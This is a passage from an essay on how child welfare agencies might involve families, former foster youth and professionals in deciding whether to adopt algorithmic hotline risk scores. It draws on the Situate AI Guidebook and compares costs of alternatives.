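A parent who beats a child has an interest in avoiding an investigation that the child may badly need. The workshops included almost no former foster youth or adoptees, and Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that such people might see things differently. If a county let a similar group decide whether to use a risk score, its members would have good reasons to fear needless investigations but much less experience of being a child whom CPS failed to help.

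Better recruitment would solve only part of this problem. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that children are "also stakeholders, but they don't have any agency," because the law doesn't let them make such decisions. Many of the children at greatest risk are too young to explain what is happening to them.

One reply is that children have no more say when an agency decides alone. Officials are supposed to protect children, but they also want to avoid scandals and stay within a budget. Another is that parents often want what is good for their children, who also suffer when CPS removes them from a safe home. But this second reply is weakest for the families that a screening tool is supposed to find, because the parent may be the danger.

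Former foster youth and teenagers now in care could speak from experience. A CPS administrator in the workshops called families, "particularly even youth," the experts on their own lives. People who have been in foster care won't all agree, and because the system found them, they can't fully represent children whose reports a screener turned away. An agency also has no list it could use to invite adults whose childhood abuse nobody reported.

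Children's attorneys, pediatricians and teachers can speak for children who are too young to take part, but each sees only some children. A pediatrician in an emergency room treats children with injuries, while an attorney represents children whose cases have already reached court. An agency should therefore include several such people and also look at hospital records, which contain some evidence about infants.

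Children's absence from the decision is a strong reason not to give investigated parents a veto of their own, but it does little to justify leaving the decision to the agency, which would also be choosing on the children's behalf.

### A process that can end in "no"

The best time to reject a tool is before anyone has paid for it. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before discovering that over 90% of the resulting accusations were false. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) cites this case to explain why agencies need to ask early whether a proposed tool should exist. The researchers developed the guidebook over eight months with 21 agency leaders, developers and frontline workers, and 11 community advocates, some from groups that help parents deal with the child welfare system.

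The guidebook contains 132 questions: 52 about goals and intended use, 38 about social and legal matters, 18 about data and modeling, and 24 about how the agency would run the tool. One question is what evidence shows that the problem exists and that technology could help. Another is what new problems would follow if the tool worked perfectly. For example, a hotline model that found every dangerous home might flag more homes than the county could investigate.

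A facilitator chooses the topics and the participants, who then discuss some of the questions. The facilitator writes a report that gives a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counterarguments. The agency publishes the report and takes comments at public meetings and anonymously online. The researchers first planned to require the group to reach consensus, but dropped this because participants thought it impractical.

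The current version of the guidebook gives families little power. It supports discussions among agency staff but not between staff and community members, which several participants also wanted. It ends in a recommendation that the agency's leaders can presumably ignore.

An agency that starts with a problem, such as screeners missing repeated reports about the same child, leaves more possibilities open than one that starts by deciding it needs a predictive model. AIM Lab's toolkit for assessing the effects of algorithms advises agencies to begin at this stage and seek residents' own ideas for solving the problem differently. Data & Society (2026) also wants community engagement before a tool goes into use, though it sees some value in late engagement because it prepares people to take part next time. Late engagement is much less useful to a parent who wants to stop the current tool.

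**Agencies should compare the tool with other options.** Officials who follow a 2024 checklist from Digital Government Hub compare AI with the alternatives before they check whether their data are good enough. Liu and colleagues add that an agency should count the full cost of owning a system and consider what it would do without one. The table shows a possible comparison for a hotline, using figures from Larimer and Allegheny Counties and an assumed cost of $75,000 per worker.

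| Option | Approximate cost | Evidence that it improves screening |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | $280,000 over two years, then $15,000 a year (Larimer) | Fewer injuries in one randomized trial, though chance could explain the result; mixed findings elsewhere |
| An extra hour for each referral | $675,000 a year (Allegheny) | Nobody seems to have measured the effect |
| A ten-minute team discussion of each referral | Over $600,000 a year (Allegheny) | No trial against screeners working alone |
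| An automatic list of earlier reports | Unknown | No trial |

Allegheny County handles far more referrals than Larimer County, so the costs aren't directly comparable. The score still looks better here than its critics might expect, partly because researchers have tested scores but have hardly tested the other options. A fair process could therefore lead to building the tool, or to trying the list of earlier reports first, since that might solve the stated problem without predicting anything.

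The group should include people who disagree. For a hotline tool, it might consist of investigated parents, former foster youth, children's attorneys, screeners and a pediatrician. Some frontline workers told the guidebook's developers that they would feel safer meeting among themselves before presenting their concerns to the larger group. Parents, who have more to fear from the agency, might want the same. Community advocates asked for payment and for the agency to report back on what it did with their advice.

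*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends putting the group's authority and limits in writing, recording why each participant was included, and keeping a log of the arguments. It also recommends a fallback procedure for when the group can't agree, which could determine the result. The agency has little reason to compromise if the project then goes ahead anyway, but it has to win over at least some of its critics if disagreement means there will be no tool.

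An elected county board may be the best body to make the final decision, because it answers both to people who fear needless investigations and to people who fear missed abuse. Stapleton and colleagues suggest laws modeled on an ACLU bill that requires elected representatives to approve surveillance technology. But investigated parents are a small and often unpopular minority, and a board could easily overlook them, so it should at least have to answer the group's main objections in writing. On Arnstein's ladder, this arrangement would still be placation, since the group would advise and the board would decide. It would become a partnership if the group could block a purchase until the two sides agreed.

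Agencies should publish their refusals to build a tool as well as their approvals. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of AI incidents. Agencies and companies had dropped 85% of them after putting them into use, and only 5% at the proposal stage. Early refusals may be more common than this suggests, because a system that nobody builds seldom makes the news. But an official considering a hotline model has few examples of other agencies saying no, or of their reasons. A two-page public notice explaining each refusal would help the next county and let critics check whether the reasons were sound.

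### Whether such a process works

The evidence so far comes mostly from designing these methods, not from using them to make decisions. The agencies that helped develop the Situate AI Guidebook planned to explore it through pilots, but the 2024 paper has no results from them, and Kawakami and colleagues label the first version a work in progress on its web page. Saxena and colleagues did a preliminary check of their method for spotting unsuitable AI projects on six case studies, but this didn't test whether an agency with money to spend would follow the method's advice.

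One story from the guidebook's interviews suggests that good questions may not be enough. An agency's leaders asked a team to build a model that would find fraud where nobody suspected it. The team saw that the model would raise many false alarms and lead to intrusive investigations, and tried to talk the leaders out of it, but didn't have the power to refuse.

A pilot should therefore measure how discussion affects the agency's decisions, as well as the quality of the discussion. The guidebook's criteria for success include better communication among staff and earlier attention to ethics, and an agency could meet them all while approving every proposal. The agency would learn more by recording each proposal before the discussion begins, then counting how many it changed, replaced with something simpler or dropped, and noting whose objections led to those decisions.
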